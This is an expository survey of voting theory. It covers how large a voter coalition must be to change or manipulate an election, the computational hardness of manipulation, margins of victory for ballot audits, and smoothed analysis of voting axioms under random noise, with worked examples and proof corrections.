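Small coalitions can be powerful under some anonymous rules. One voter among a million can elect any candidate under the earlier rule that numbers the candidates and picks the winner by a remainder, even though that rule meets all the assumptions of the large-coalition theorem when votes are uniform. A hyperplane rule, by contrast, has a fixed, finite set of flat boundaries, so the elections within one ballot of a boundary form thinner layers as n grows.

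### From powerlessness to absolute power

The results of 2007 and 2008 left out coalitions whose size is exactly proportional to √n. To study them, Mossel and colleagues magnify histogram space around the average histogram by a factor of √n. If p(π) is the probability of the ranking π, the magnified deviation

√n × (h − p)

approaches a multivariate normal distribution. The variance in the direction of π is p(π)(1 − p(π)), and the covariance between two rankings π and π′ is −p(π)p(π′). It is negative because a vote for one ranking is a vote that the other doesn't get.

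Magnification leaves hyperplanes through p in place and moves all others away at a rate of √n, so the others drop out of the limit. The remaining hyperplanes all pass through p and divide the space into cones that meet there. On this scale, t√n voters can move the histogram by 2t. The limiting probability that some coalition of this size can change the result is therefore the probability that a normally distributed point lies within 2t of a cone with a different winner.

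This probability rises smoothly with t, because the set of such points grows continuously and the normal distribution has no jumps. It is above zero for every positive t, because the point may land near the tip of the cones, where a small change in the votes can produce any outcome. It is always below one, because the point may land far inside a cone. Mossel and colleagues prove the same for a given coalition, and for both the power to change the winner and the power to elect any candidate.

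A contrived tie rule can create an exception. Suppose a version of plurality elects c whenever exactly half the voters rank a above b. An exact half is possible only when the number of voters is even, so the probability that a coalition can change the result alternates between two values as voters are added one at a time, and does not converge. The upper bound for small coalitions still applies, because that bound covers every hyperplane.

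To derive that bound, let M be the number of hyperplanes through the average histogram. At a right angle to any one of them, the magnified histogram has a normal distribution with variance at least δ. The probability of landing within distance t of the boundary is therefore at most √(2/π) × Mt/√δ. A coalition of t√n voters can move the histogram twice that far, so its probability of being able to change the result is at most

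2√(2/π) × Mt/√δ.

With two candidates and fair coins, M = 1 and δ = 1/2, so the bound is 2.26t. The true probability is about 1.60t when t is small. For plurality with three candidates and uniform votes, M = 3 and δ = 1/6, so the bound is 11.7t. The true value is about 2.9t. Ten voters in a million (t = 0.01) can therefore change a plurality result about 3 per cent of the time, compared with a bound of just under 12 per cent. Putting t = n^(p−1/2) into the bound recovers Xia and Conitzer's rate for small coalitions. Xia has since found exact rates for coalitions of different sizes.

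### Voters who want the change

The probabilities so far measure a coalition's power to change a result, whether or not its members prefer the new one. In the two-candidate example, the voters who switch from a to b elect the candidate they like less, so they would do it only for a bribe. Manipulation in the sense of Gibbard and Satterthwaite requires that the members prefer the new result, so it is rarer than the power to change the result.

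Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, count only coalitions whose members all prefer the new winner. Under plurality, a voter who prefers *b* to the winner *a* did not vote for *a*. Switching this voter's ballot to *b* cuts *a*'s lead over *b* by one, whereas bribing a supporter of *a* to vote for *b* cuts it by two. The smallest manipulating coalition is therefore about as large as *a*'s lead, or about twice as many voters as a briber would need.

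Pritchard and Wilson show that, for uniformly random votes under a positional scoring rule, the size of this coalition divided by √n has a limiting distribution. For the three rules in the table, this is the distribution of a constant times the gap between the largest and second-largest of m independent standard normal variables. The table gives the constants derived from their formulas. In each row, a larger constant means a larger coalition is needed.

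| Candidates | Plurality | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | – | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

With three candidates, changing the result under the Borda count takes a coalition about 1.7 times as large as under plurality. Borda is more resistant than 2-approval with four candidates, but less resistant with five or six. By the same formulas, Borda is again more resistant with 17 or more, so a comparison for one number of candidates may not hold for another.

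Veto is different because sometimes no coalition of any size can manipulate the result. Voters who prefer b to a never veto b, so they cannot raise b's score. They can only shift vetoes from other candidates to a. The total of all scores is fixed, so b can finish first only if b already has at least the average score. With three candidates and uniform votes, the runner-up scores below the average in half of all large elections.

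### Is manipulation hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that elections might be safe in practice if finding a successful manipulation took too much computation. Researchers later proved the problem NP-hard for many rules. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the square-root law makes most cases easy to decide. A coalition much smaller than √n almost certainly can't change the winner, and one much larger almost certainly can if the electorate is balanced. Procaccia and Rosenschein turned this into an algorithm that uses little more than the coalition's size. It returns a question mark when the size is proportional to √n, which is where they expected any typically hard cases to be.

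Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, looked for them by experiment. He used the veto rule with three candidates and weighted votes, and ran 10,000 elections for each setting. The probability that k manipulators could elect their chosen candidate closely followed the curve

1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n).

The chance that the coalition can make its candidate win starts at 1/3, the chance that this candidate wins without help, and reaches about 0.75 at k = √n. A standard algorithm solved every problem with little search, even at the critical size. Walsh did find hard cases in "hung" elections, where all the other voters veto the manipulators' candidate and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight, so it has to divide its weights equally between the two rivals. But adding a single random voter with a weight similar to a manipulator's made the problem easy again.

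Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, also tested instant-runoff voting, which is NP-hard for even one voter to manipulate when the number of candidates is unlimited. The votes were uniform, correlated or sampled from real ballots, including those of ten teams of scientists who ranked spacecraft trajectories for NASA. In each of millions of elections, with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, Walsh's program took at most a few minutes to find a manipulation or prove that none existed. The best known upper bound on the search grew by a factor of 1.62 per candidate, but with uniform votes the search itself grew by a factor of only about 1.008.

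Mossel and colleagues see their theorem as support for these findings. In many computational problems, the hardest cases are found where the probability that a solution exists jumps suddenly, and problems where it changes gradually are often easy. This is only an observed pattern, so a gradual change alone doesn't prove that manipulation is easy.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of candidates, which already makes manipulation much easier to compute when votes have equal weight. With three candidates, 100 manipulators can divide themselves among the six rankings in about 97 million ways, which a computer can check one by one. The number of ways grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition. The theorem doesn't cover hardness that comes from a growing number of candidates, where the evidence comes from experiments like Walsh's. These results indicate that computational hardness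 is a weak protection against manipulation, although they don't rule out hard cases in electorates with unusual patterns of votes.

### Margins of victory and audits

The margin of victory is the smallest number of changed ballots that would alter the outcome. The probability that it is at most t√n equals the probability that some coalition of t√n voters can change the result, so it also rises smoothly with t. Easy computation is desirable here because election officials need the margin to check a count.

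In one kind of audit, officials draw random paper ballots and compare each with the machine's record of it. If the margin is V and the announced winner is wrong, at least V of the N records are wrong. The probability that s random draws miss all of them is at most (1 − V/N)^s. To bring this probability below 5 per cent, the officials must check about 3N/V ballots and find no mismatch. With a million ballots, a margin of 10,000 requires about 300 checks and a margin of 500 requires about 6,000. If each voter decides by flipping a fair coin, the typical margin is of order √N, so the required sample is too.

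Under plurality, the margin is easy to calculate. It is half the difference in votes between the winner and the runner-up, because changing a ballot can take a vote from one and give it to the other (*Doing More With Less*, 2025). The margin is harder to calculate for instant-runoff voting, since a few ballots can change who is eliminated in an early round. The single transferable vote, which fills several seats by a similar process of elimination and transfer, is among the hardest rules to calculate it for, according to *STV Audit Graphs* (2026).

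An audit can use a lower bound on the margin instead of the exact value, but it then needs a larger sample. In *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026) improved an algorithm for computing such bounds and obtained higher bounds for real elections. *STV Audit Graphs* derives bounds from a graph of the ways the count could plausibly go. If no shift of up to M in the tallies changes the result, and each changed ballot shifts the tallies by at most two, then changing fewer than M/2 ballots can't change the result. The same factor of two appears in the distance 2k/n.

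### Unbalanced and correlated electorates

The square-root law describes electorates that are balanced on average, and few real electorates are. Pritchard and Wilson acknowledge that critics find uniform votes unrealistic. They use uniform votes as a severe test of a rule, because such votes tend to produce narrow margins, which make manipulation easier.

*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) drops the balance condition but still assumes that votes are drawn independently from one distribution. For any generalised scoring rule, the number of changes needed is almost always zero, of the order of √n, of the order of n, or infinite. The changes can be bribed, added or deleted votes, and the goal can be to elect a candidate, to defeat one or to change the winner. If each voter chooses between a and b by a fair coin toss, electing a under majority rule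 takes no changes half the time and about √n otherwise. If each voter chooses a with probability 0.49, it takes about 0.01n changes. If the rule always elects b, no number of changes is enough.

Rules outside the class can require a different number of changed ballots. Suppose b must lead by at least n^(3/4) votes to win. If a million voters each choose between the two candidates with equal probability, b needs a lead of about 31,600, but the actual lead is usually within 2,000 of zero. Electing b then takes about 16,000 changed ballots. This number grows faster than √n but more slowly than n.

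Larger coalitions may still be able to manipulate an election that is safe from coalitions of order √n. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) studies a model in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise chooses at random. The coalition can be any size, but its members must all prefer the new winner. Under plurality, manipulation is almost always possible in large electorates when θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), and almost never possible when θ is above it.

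For three candidates this threshold is 1/7. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the favoured ranking is a>b>c. Candidate a then has 40 per cent of first places, but 45 per cent of voters prefer b to a and can elect b by all voting for b. About a tenth of the electorate must switch from c to b, so a coalition of order √n would be too small to change the result. Under instant-runoff voting the threshold is zero, so even a slight concentration on one ranking makes large elections resistant.

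*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extends the analysis to the other standard rules for ranked ballots. Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Young's rule all have the same threshold, although Young's rule is not a generalised scoring rule. The thresholds also predict how most rules rank by vulnerability to manipulation on ballots from Netflix ratings and from real elections collected by the organisation FairVote, but they are less accurate for Bucklin voting and rules based on vetoes.

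Some other assumptions are easier to relax. Mossel and colleagues show that their method still works when voters are spread evenly along a political spectrum, even though many rankings then never occur. Later work replaces the single distribution with an arbitrary starting profile and adds a little noise to each vote.

Independence matters more, because news or a scandal can move many voters in the same direction. Suppose a's support is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, and each voter then chooses a with that probability. The typical lead is then proportional to n instead of √n. Among a million voters, the probability that some coalition of 500 can flip the result is about 1 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for fair coins. If a's support can be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent.

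## Axioms that fail across whole regions of elections

The conclusions of the square-root law depend on the distribution that votes are assumed to follow. Flanigan and colleagues remove this dependence by starting from any profile, including the one where a rule does worst, and then changing each vote slightly at random. This noise moves an election away from isolated counterexamples, but it can't remove a failure if the surrounding elections are counterexamples too.

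### Noise around a worst-case profile

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on some inputs. They added a little Gaussian noise to the worst possible input and bounded the expected running time. Lirong Xia applied the idea to voting in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020). In Xia's model, an adversary gives each voter a type, which is a probability distribution over rankings, and each voter then draws a ranking from it independently.

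Flanigan and colleagues use a slightly narrower model. The adversary chooses a ranking for every voter, and the same kind of noise then acts on each ranking independently, at a level φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 all voters keep their rankings, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely. The noise can take any form in between that treats the candidates alike and has probabilities that change continuously with φ. In the simplest form, each voter draws a uniformly random ranking with probability φ and otherwise keeps the old one.

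A rule smoothed-satisfies an axiom if, for every φ above zero, the probability that the rule violates the axiom goes to zero as the number of voters grows. This convergence must be uniform over all starting profiles and all noise levels from φ to 1.

A rule smoothed-violates an axiom if there are a starting profile and a φ above zero such that, with noise at any level up to φ, the probability that the rule fails the axiom goes to one as we add more copies of the profile.

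The second definition isn't the negation of the first, because an axiom can meet neither. Consider a contrived axiom that fails whenever an odd number of voters rank candidate a first. If the noise can turn any ranking into any other, the probability of failure approaches one half, so neither definition applies. The definitions also cover different noise levels, because a smoothed violation only has to hold at low noise.

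### Three axioms as labels

A voting rule violates Condorcet consistency at every profile where a Condorcet winner exists but is not the sole winner. The majority axiom makes the same requirement for a majority winner, a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. A majority winner beats every rival head to head, so a rule that violates the majority axiom at a profile also violates Condorcet consistency there.

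Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the choice between two candidates to depend only on how voters compare those two. For rules that elect a winner, Flanigan and colleagues define whether the axiom is true or false at each profile. If a wins at a profile, the axiom is false there if the voters could make some other candidate b win without any of them changing the order of a and b. Checking this at one profile means looking at many others.

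### Why a ball of counterexamples survives

Low noise keeps a large electorate close to its starting point. Each changed vote moves the histogram by at most 2/n, so the histogram can move a distance of ε only if at least a share ε/2 of the voters change their rankings. At φ = 0 nobody does. By continuity, we can choose φ low enough that each voter changes with a probability well below ε/2. The voters change independently, so in a large electorate the share who change is almost certainly below ε/2 as well. For every starting profile and every noise level up to φ, the probability that the histogram moves less than ε is at least

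1 − exp(−ε²n/2).

(The lemma as Flanigan and colleagues print it lacks the minus sign, which would make this bound negative. Their proof also lets a share ε of the votes change, twice as many as the distance allows, but choosing a lower φ repairs this.)

Now suppose that a counterexample lies at the centre of a ball of counterexamples, so that the axiom fails at every histogram closer than some distance r. Copying the starting profile doesn't move its histogram. Setting ε = r, we find that the election stays inside the ball after the noise, and the axiom therefore still fails, with probability at least

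1 − exp(−r²n/2).

This probability goes to one as n grows, so the rule smoothed-violates the axiom. Independence is needed only to keep the number of changed votes small. The axiom still fails even if the changes are coordinated, as long as they affect less than a fraction r/2 of the voters.

### A majority winner who loses

Suppose three voters have a>b>c and two have b>c>a. A majority ranks a first, but the Borda count elects b, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c, so the majority axiom fails.

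We can take the radius of the ball to be 0.1. Any histogram inside the ball differs from the one at the centre in less than 5 per cent of the votes. Candidate a started with 60 per cent of first places, so a still has more than 55 per cent. Candidate b started with a lead over a of 0.2 points per voter. The change that reduces this lead most is from b>c>a to a>c>b, which takes two points from b and gives two to a. If less than 5 per cent of voters make this change, the lead falls by less than 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points per voter, so b stays ahead of a. The axiom therefore fails throughout the ball.

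If r = 0.1 and each voter changes ranking with a probability of at most 3 per cent, the probability of failure with n voters is at least 1 − exp(−n/200). This lower bound is 39 per cent for 100 voters, 92 per cent for 500 and 99.3 per cent for 1,000.

The failure persists under much more noise than this. If each voter draws a completely random ranking with probability φ, candidate a's expected share of first places is 0.6(1 − φ) + φ/3, which stays above one half until φ reaches 3/8. Beyond that point, the Borda count still elects b, but the axiom holds in almost every large electorate because there is no longer a majority winner.

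At the same profile, by contrast, Borda still violates Condorcet consistency under any amount of this noise short of complete randomness. After the noise, a beats each rival with an expected 0.6 − 0.1φ of the votes, which is more than half for every φ below 1, but b still has the highest Borda score.

The ball argument also applies to properties that don't involve a voting rule. In the earlier cycle, where the voters split equally over a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, a sixth of the voters would have to change their rankings to undo a majority. Every histogram less than 1/3 away from this one therefore also has a cycle, so low noise doesn't remove the cycle.

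### Five kinds of rule and four axioms

Flanigan and colleagues apply the argument to positional scoring rules, maximin (which they call minimax), Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule. The fourth axiom is consistency, the earlier requirement about merging electorates. They prove that whenever one of these rules fails one of the four axioms, the rule also smoothed-violates that axiom.

| Rule | Condorcet | Majority | Consistency | Irrelevant alternatives |
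|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | smoothed-violates | satisfies | satisfies | smoothed-violates |
| Other positional rules | smoothed-violates | smoothed-violates | satisfies | smoothed-violates |
| Maximin | satisfies | satisfies | smoothed-violates | smoothed-violates |
| Kemeny | satisfies | satisfies | smoothed-violates | smoothed-violates |
| Copeland | satisfies | satisfies | smoothed-violates | smoothed-violates |

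Plurality can't fail the majority axiom, because nobody can have more first places than a majority winner. It fails Condorcet consistency in the nine-voter election (four a>b>c, three b>c>a and two c>b>a), where a wins although b is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a leads in first places by a ninth of the electorate, and b beats a head-to-head by the same margin, so every histogram closer than 1/9 is also a counterexample. With 900 voters in these proportions and low enough noise, plurality still fails Condorcet consistency with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent.

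Every positional rule other than plurality gives some weight to second place. Suppose the weights are scaled so that first place is worth 1, second place s and last place 0. Let a share 1/2 + s/(4(2 − s)) of the voters rank a first and b second, and let the rest rank b first and a last. Then a has a majority of first places, but b leads a by s/4 points per voter, so the rule fails the majority criterion. For the Borda count with three candidates, s is 1/2 and the two groups are 7/12 and 5/12 of the voters. As s approaches zero, a's share of first places approaches 1/2 and b's lead approaches zero, which is consistent with plurality always satisfying the criterion.

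Maximin, Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, so they satisfy the first two axioms. They fail consistency because a candidate can win two electorates with different patterns of majorities, and combining the votes can then produce majorities under which someone else wins. If both electorates and the combined electorate have clear winners, the failure persists under small changes to the votes.

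### Irrelevant alternatives

All five kinds of rule fail independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under plurality, the nine-voter election is again a counterexample. If the two c>b>a voters move c below b, b wins with five first places to a's four, although no voter has changed the order of a and b.

Two voters are enough to show the failure for the other positional rules, where first, second and third place score 1, s and 0, with s above zero. If one voter has a>c>b and the other b>a>c, then a scores 1 + s, b scores 1 and c scores s, so a wins. If both voters move only c, giving a>b>c and b>c>a, then b scores 1 + s, a scores 1 and c scores s, so b wins. Flanigan and colleagues use a different example, which doesn't cover every positional rule. Under the Borda count, a third candidate in their example ties with the intended winner when there are five candidates and wins when there are six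 or more. The two-voter example extends to any number of candidates if we copy it and rotate the additional candidates through the remaining places.

In the earlier cycle, 40 voters have a>b>c, 35 have b>c>a and 25 have c>a>b. Maximin and Kemeny's rule both elect a, although c beats a by 60 to 40. If all voters move b to the bottom, c beats both rivals and wins.

Each of these counterexamples lies in a ball of counterexamples because both elections in the pair have clear winners. If noise changes a few votes in the first election, we can change the same voters' ballots in the second so that each voter still ranks the two candidates in the same order in both. Each election keeps its winner, so the altered first election is also a counterexample.

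Copeland's rule with three candidates is an exception that the theorem does not account for. If a beats b, then b can get at most one point, from beating c, and a has at least one point from beating b. So b can never win alone while the voters keep their order of a and b. The axiom can fail only where a and b tie exactly, and noise almost always moves a large electorate away from such a tie.

With five candidates, the failures do fill a region. Write X for the candidates c, d and e, and suppose nine voters hold these rankings:

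- Three have a>b>X, three have b>X>a and three have X>a>b.
- Within each group of three, one voter orders X as c>d>e, one as d>e>c and one as e>c>d.

In the first election, all majorities are 6 to 3. Candidate b beats c, d and e and wins with three points, while c, d and e have two each and a has one. If everyone moves c, d and e to the bottom, a beats all four rivals and wins. The second election is a counterexample, and because no contest in either election is tied, every election near the second is also a counterexample.

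More noise helped with the majority axiom, but it doesn't help with this one. Suppose votes are completely random (φ = 1) and plurality elects a in a large electorate. About half the voters prefer b to a. If all of them put b first, and half of the others put c first, then b wins with half the first places against a quarter each for a and c. So plurality fails the axiom with probability approaching one as the electorate grows.

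*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) notes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and suggests that the axiom is too strong, since how two candidates a and b perform against other candidates can be relevant to choosing between them. The paper instead requires that if a wins alone, changing the margin of a contest between two other candidates must not make b win alone. Copeland's rule and maximin satisfy this weaker requirement.

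### Is simplicity to blame?

Flanigan and colleagues find that simple counterexamples are enough throughout their table. They suggest that regions of failure arise naturally from interpretable rules and axioms, which "behave similarly on similar profiles". If so, a rule that avoids these failures may have to be harder to understand.

Much of this similarity comes from the geometry. Under any hyperplane rule, the winner stays the same near every point off the hyperplanes. A strict majority also remains after a small enough change in the votes. So if an election violates the Condorcet or majority axiom and does not lie on one of the rule's finitely many hyperplanes, every election in some ball around it violates the axiom too.

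A rule can also fail an axiom only on hyperplanes. For example, a rule could follow maximin except when exactly 60 per cent of voters rank a first, and then elect b. It would fail the majority axiom on a single hyperplane. That rule is contrived, but Copeland's rule with three candidates is simple, and it fails independence of irrelevant alternatives only at ties. So a simple rule that fails an axiom is likely, but not certain, to fail it across a whole region.

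We also can't infer from a smoothed violation how often an axiom fails in practice. One ball of elections is enough to establish the violation, even if real electorates rarely fall inside it. The Borda count smoothed-violates the majority axiom, but with three candidates and completely random votes, it almost never violates the axiom in large electorates because there is almost never a majority winner. Xia has worked out how the probability of satisfying Condorcet consistency changes as the electorate grows.

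### Arrow's theorem under noise

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is best known from the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. It requires a procedure to compare any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists it with three other conditions. The procedure must also handle any coherent individual preferences, respect unanimous ones, and not always follow one person's strict preferences. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four conditions.

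Arrow's theorem is about procedures that rank all the candidates, but Flanigan and colleagues use a version for rules that choose winners. In this version, no rule for three or more candidates satisfies all three of independence of irrelevant alternatives, unanimity (a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win) and non-dictatorship (the winner must not always be the same voter's first choice).

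Ordinary rules fail the first of these axioms in whole regions, but the impossibility still does not hold under noise, because non-dictatorship is very easy to satisfy. For example, if a rule elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one for each size of electorate, voter 1 is not a dictator.

Each exception also makes independence of irrelevant alternatives fail at some other profiles. If c wins at the exceptional profile, the axiom fails wherever voter 1 ranks a first and every voter orders a and c as in the exceptional profile. Noise almost never produces such a match. If each of 1,000 voters has at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up with the opposite order of a and c, the probability of a match is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. The rule therefore smoothed-satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and unanimity.

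Flanigan and colleagues find this workaround unsatisfying and propose a stronger axiom, local non-dictatorship. It holds at a profile if every voter could cast some ballot whose first choice doesn't win, with all other ballots fixed. The near-dictatorship fails this axiom almost everywhere. They leave open whether any rule can smoothed-satisfy all three axioms when local non-dictatorship replaces the original condition.

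No later paper seems to have settled this question, but as worded it has an easy answer. One example is the rule that elects a unless all voters rank the same other candidate first, in which case that candidate wins. This rule satisfies unanimity everywhere and, if there are at least two voters, local non-dictatorship everywhere. The other voters can't be unanimous for both b and c, so any voter can rank one of the two first and a still wins. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails only if every voter prefers the same candidate to a. If the noise gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, the chance of such a failure goes to zero as the electorate grows.

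This solution is as trivial as the near-dictatorship. It works because unanimity restricts only profiles that noise almost never produces. A harder version of the question could require a candidate to win with 99 per cent of first places. Suppose we change the rule to meet this requirement, and half the voters start with b>c>a and half with c>b>a. The rule elects a. After low noise, more than 99 per cent of voters still prefer b to a, and b would win if they all moved b to the top. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then fails with probability approaching one. Some other rule might still pass the harder test.

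*Dictatorial profiles* (2026) also treats dictatorship one profile at a time. It proves that if a rule satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, every profile is dictatorial, and that the rule is then a dictatorship. The proof requires both axioms to hold without exception, so it doesn't apply to rules that violate either one, even rarely.

Other researchers have studied near-misses of Arrow's theorem for completely random votes (φ = 1). The rules they consider satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly but can produce a cyclic group ranking at some profiles. With three candidates and n voters, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule meeting his other conditions produces a cycle with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ, which is negligible in a large electorate. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved a lower bound that doesn't shrink as voters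 are added, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to breaching unanimity. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, strengthened the bound.

An earlier theorem by Gil Kalai covers only neutral rules. *Classification aggregation* (2026) explains that the theorem needs some such restriction to exclude rules that always output the same ranking. Neutrality also excludes the rule that nearly always elects *a*. None of these theorems settles the harder question, because they all require independence of irrelevant alternatives to hold at every profile.

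## Axioms that fail only near the boundaries between winners

Small random changes to the votes can remove an axiom's failures if all the counterexamples lie on or very near a rule's hyperplanes. Flanigan and colleagues use this fact to prove positive results about four axioms. One is resolvability, which requires a single winner. The other three concern groups of up to ρ(n) voters, where the maximum size ρ(n) can depend on the number of voters n:

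- Group strategyproofness: no such group can misreport its rankings and get a result that all its members like at least as much and at least one likes more.
- Group participation: no such group can get a better result, in the same sense, by staying at home.
- Group monotonicity: no such group can make a winner lose by changing its ballots without lowering that candidate on any of them.

If several candidates tie, each voter judges the result by the tied candidate they like best.

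### One property behind three axioms

Instant-runoff voting can fail all three group axioms in a single election. Suppose six voters have a>b>c, five have b>c>a and six have c>b>a. Candidate b has the fewest first places and leaves, and c then beats a by 11 to 6. Two of the a>b>c voters can elect b, whom they prefer to c, in three ways:

| What the two voters do | First places for a, b, c | Eliminated | Final round |
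|---|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 6, 5, 6 | b | c beats a, 11–6 |
| Report b>a>c | 4, 7, 6 | a | b beats c, 11–6 |
| Stay at home | 4, 5, 6 | a | b beats c, 9–6 |
| Report c>a>b | 4, 5, 8 | a | b beats c, 9–8 |

The last row is also a failure of monotonicity, because c loses after two voters move c from last place to first.

These tricks work because b is only one first place behind a. With 1,700 voters in the same proportions, b is 100 first places behind, and all three axioms hold for groups of two.

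A group can't cause any of these failures unless it can change the result. Flanigan and colleagues therefore introduce a stronger property, group stability. It holds at a profile if no change to the ballots of up to ρ(n) voters alters the outcome, or in other words if the margin of victory is greater than ρ(n). (Their formal definition requires this of every profile at once, which only a rule that ignores the votes could satisfy. Their proofs use the version for one profile at a time.)

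Group strategyproofness and group monotonicity follow immediately from group stability. Participation needs another step because abstaining changes the number of voters. For example, a rule might elect a when the number of voters is even and b when it is odd. With a fixed number of voters, changing the ballots never affects the outcome, but any voter who dislikes the winner can elect the other candidate by staying at home.

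Hyperplane rules don't have this problem, because their outcome depends only on the histogram. When k of n voters leave, the histogram moves by at most 2k/n, the same limit as when k voters change their ballots. A proof based on distances in histogram space therefore covers participation too.

Group stability is often stronger than necessary. Positional scoring rules never fail participation, because a ballot with b above the winner a gives b at least as many points as a, so withholding it can't help b overtake a. But these rules fail group stability in close elections, where one voter can change the result. A bound on how often group stability fails can therefore greatly overstate how often one of the three axioms fails.

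### Why the failures form thin layers

A group of k voters can change the outcome only within a distance of 2k/n from the rule's boundary. Every failure of group stability under a hyperplane rule therefore lies within a distance of 2ρ(n)/n from one of finitely many hyperplanes.

As the electorate grows, the slabs become thinner, but the noise also moves the histogram less because independent changes tend to cancel out. This movement is typically of order 1/√n. If ρ(n) grows more slowly than √n, the slabs shrink faster than the movement, and the chance that the histogram lands in one goes to zero.

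### From noisy votes to a normal distribution

The general proof has to cover every starting profile and every hyperplane. It also requires that, for every noise level φ above zero, each ranking has some chance of turning into any other. Mainly to simplify the results, Flanigan and colleagues also assume that the smallest of these probabilities, p, doesn't fall as φ rises.

We can write each noisy ballot as a list with a 1 for the voter's ranking and zeros elsewhere. The histogram is the average of n such lists. The lists are independent but may have different distributions, because voters can start with different rankings. By the central limit theorem, the average is approximately multivariate normal with the same mean and covariances.

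A version of the Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error in this approximation. For any convex set of histograms, the true probability and the normal probability differ by at most a constant times

(m!)^(7/4) / (√n × p^(3/2)).

The exponents come from how the proof rescales the space. The noise gives the histogram a standard deviation of at least √(p/(m!n)) in every direction, and the proof stretches the space until this becomes 1. One voter's contribution has a length of at most 2/n before stretching and at most 2√(m!/(pn)) afterwards. The cubes of the stretched lengths, summed over all n voters, come to at most 8(m!)^(3/2)/(√n × p^(3/2)). The theorem's bound is this sum times a constant times the fourth root of the dimension m! − 1, which raises the exponent of m! from 3/2 to 7/4.

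A hyperplane is a convex set, and a normal distribution that varies in every direction gives it probability zero. So the true probability of landing on the hyperplane is at most the error of the normal approximation. Under a decisive rule, ties occur only on the rule's ℓ hyperplanes, so the probability of a tie is at most ℓ times this error, which goes to zero as n grows. Every decisive hyperplane rule therefore smoothed-satisfies resolvability.

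### The chance of landing in a slab

For group stability, Flanigan and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension. They describe the hyperplane by an equation that leaves out the last ranking's share, since the other shares determine it. Let π be the ranking with the largest coefficient in this equation, ignoring signs. The proof then has three steps:

1. Fix the ballots of all voters who end up with neither π nor the last ranking. Except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n, at least np voters remain.
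2. Each remaining voter independently has one of these two rankings, so the only unknown is how many have π.
3. The histogram is within a distance δ of the hyperplane only if this number falls in a particular interval of length 2nδ. A sum of independent two-way choices rarely falls in an interval much shorter than its standard deviation.

The resulting probability is at most of the order of

δ√n/√p + 1/(p^(3/2)√n).

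(The proof as printed counts the variance from all n voters, although only those with one of the two rankings contribute. Bounding the total variance of these voters directly repairs the argument and leaves the rate unchanged.)

Setting δ to 2ρ(n)/n turns the first term into 2ρ(n)/√(np), which goes to zero if ρ(n) grows more slowly than √n. Adding the bounds for all the hyperplanes completes the proof. Every hyperplane rule, decisive or not, smoothed-satisfies group stability for groups of this size, and therefore the group versions of strategyproofness, participation and monotonicity. For example, the result covers groups of n^0.4 voters, which is about 250 voters when n is a million.

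The theorem can't extend to groups whose size is proportional to √n. One of the noise levels it covers is completely random voting, where, by the square-root law, such groups have a chance of changing the result that doesn't shrink to zero as n grows.

The noise also has to be added last. Xia studies a model in which a second adversary sees the noisy votes and changes a fixed share of them. Under many common rules, however small that share is, the probability that one further voter can change the result no longer goes to zero as the electorate grows. The adversary can move the election back to a boundary because a fixed share of a large electorate is far more than √n voters.

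### Stable ties under Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule smoothed-satisfies group stability, as every hyperplane rule does, but it smoothed-violates resolvability. An equal split of voters among a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b shows how both can hold. All three candidates tie at this profile and at every profile close enough to it, so low noise doesn't break the tie and resolvability still fails. For the same reason, a small group of voters in a large electorate can't change the set of winners, so group stability holds at this profile.

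Every non-decisive hyperplane rule also has a ball of tied elections and therefore smoothed-violates resolvability.

Copeland's ties are common when there is no Condorcet winner, even with many candidates. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) reports simulations with 75 voters and 10,000 majority cycles for each number of candidates. Copeland's rule tied in 87 per cent of these elections with five candidates and in 50 per cent with ten. The paper argues that any tie-breaker would be used so often that it would in effect create a different voting system. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the candidates would restore resolvability, and by the same theorem the new rule would still smoothed-satisfy group stability.

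### Impossibility theorems under noise

Some impossibility theorems, such as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no longer hold if we require an axiom only to be smoothed-satisfied. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, every candidate can win and no voter is a dictator, so the theorem implies that in some profiles a voter can gain by misreporting. But once noise is added to the votes, the probability that any group smaller than order √n can gain by misreporting goes to zero.

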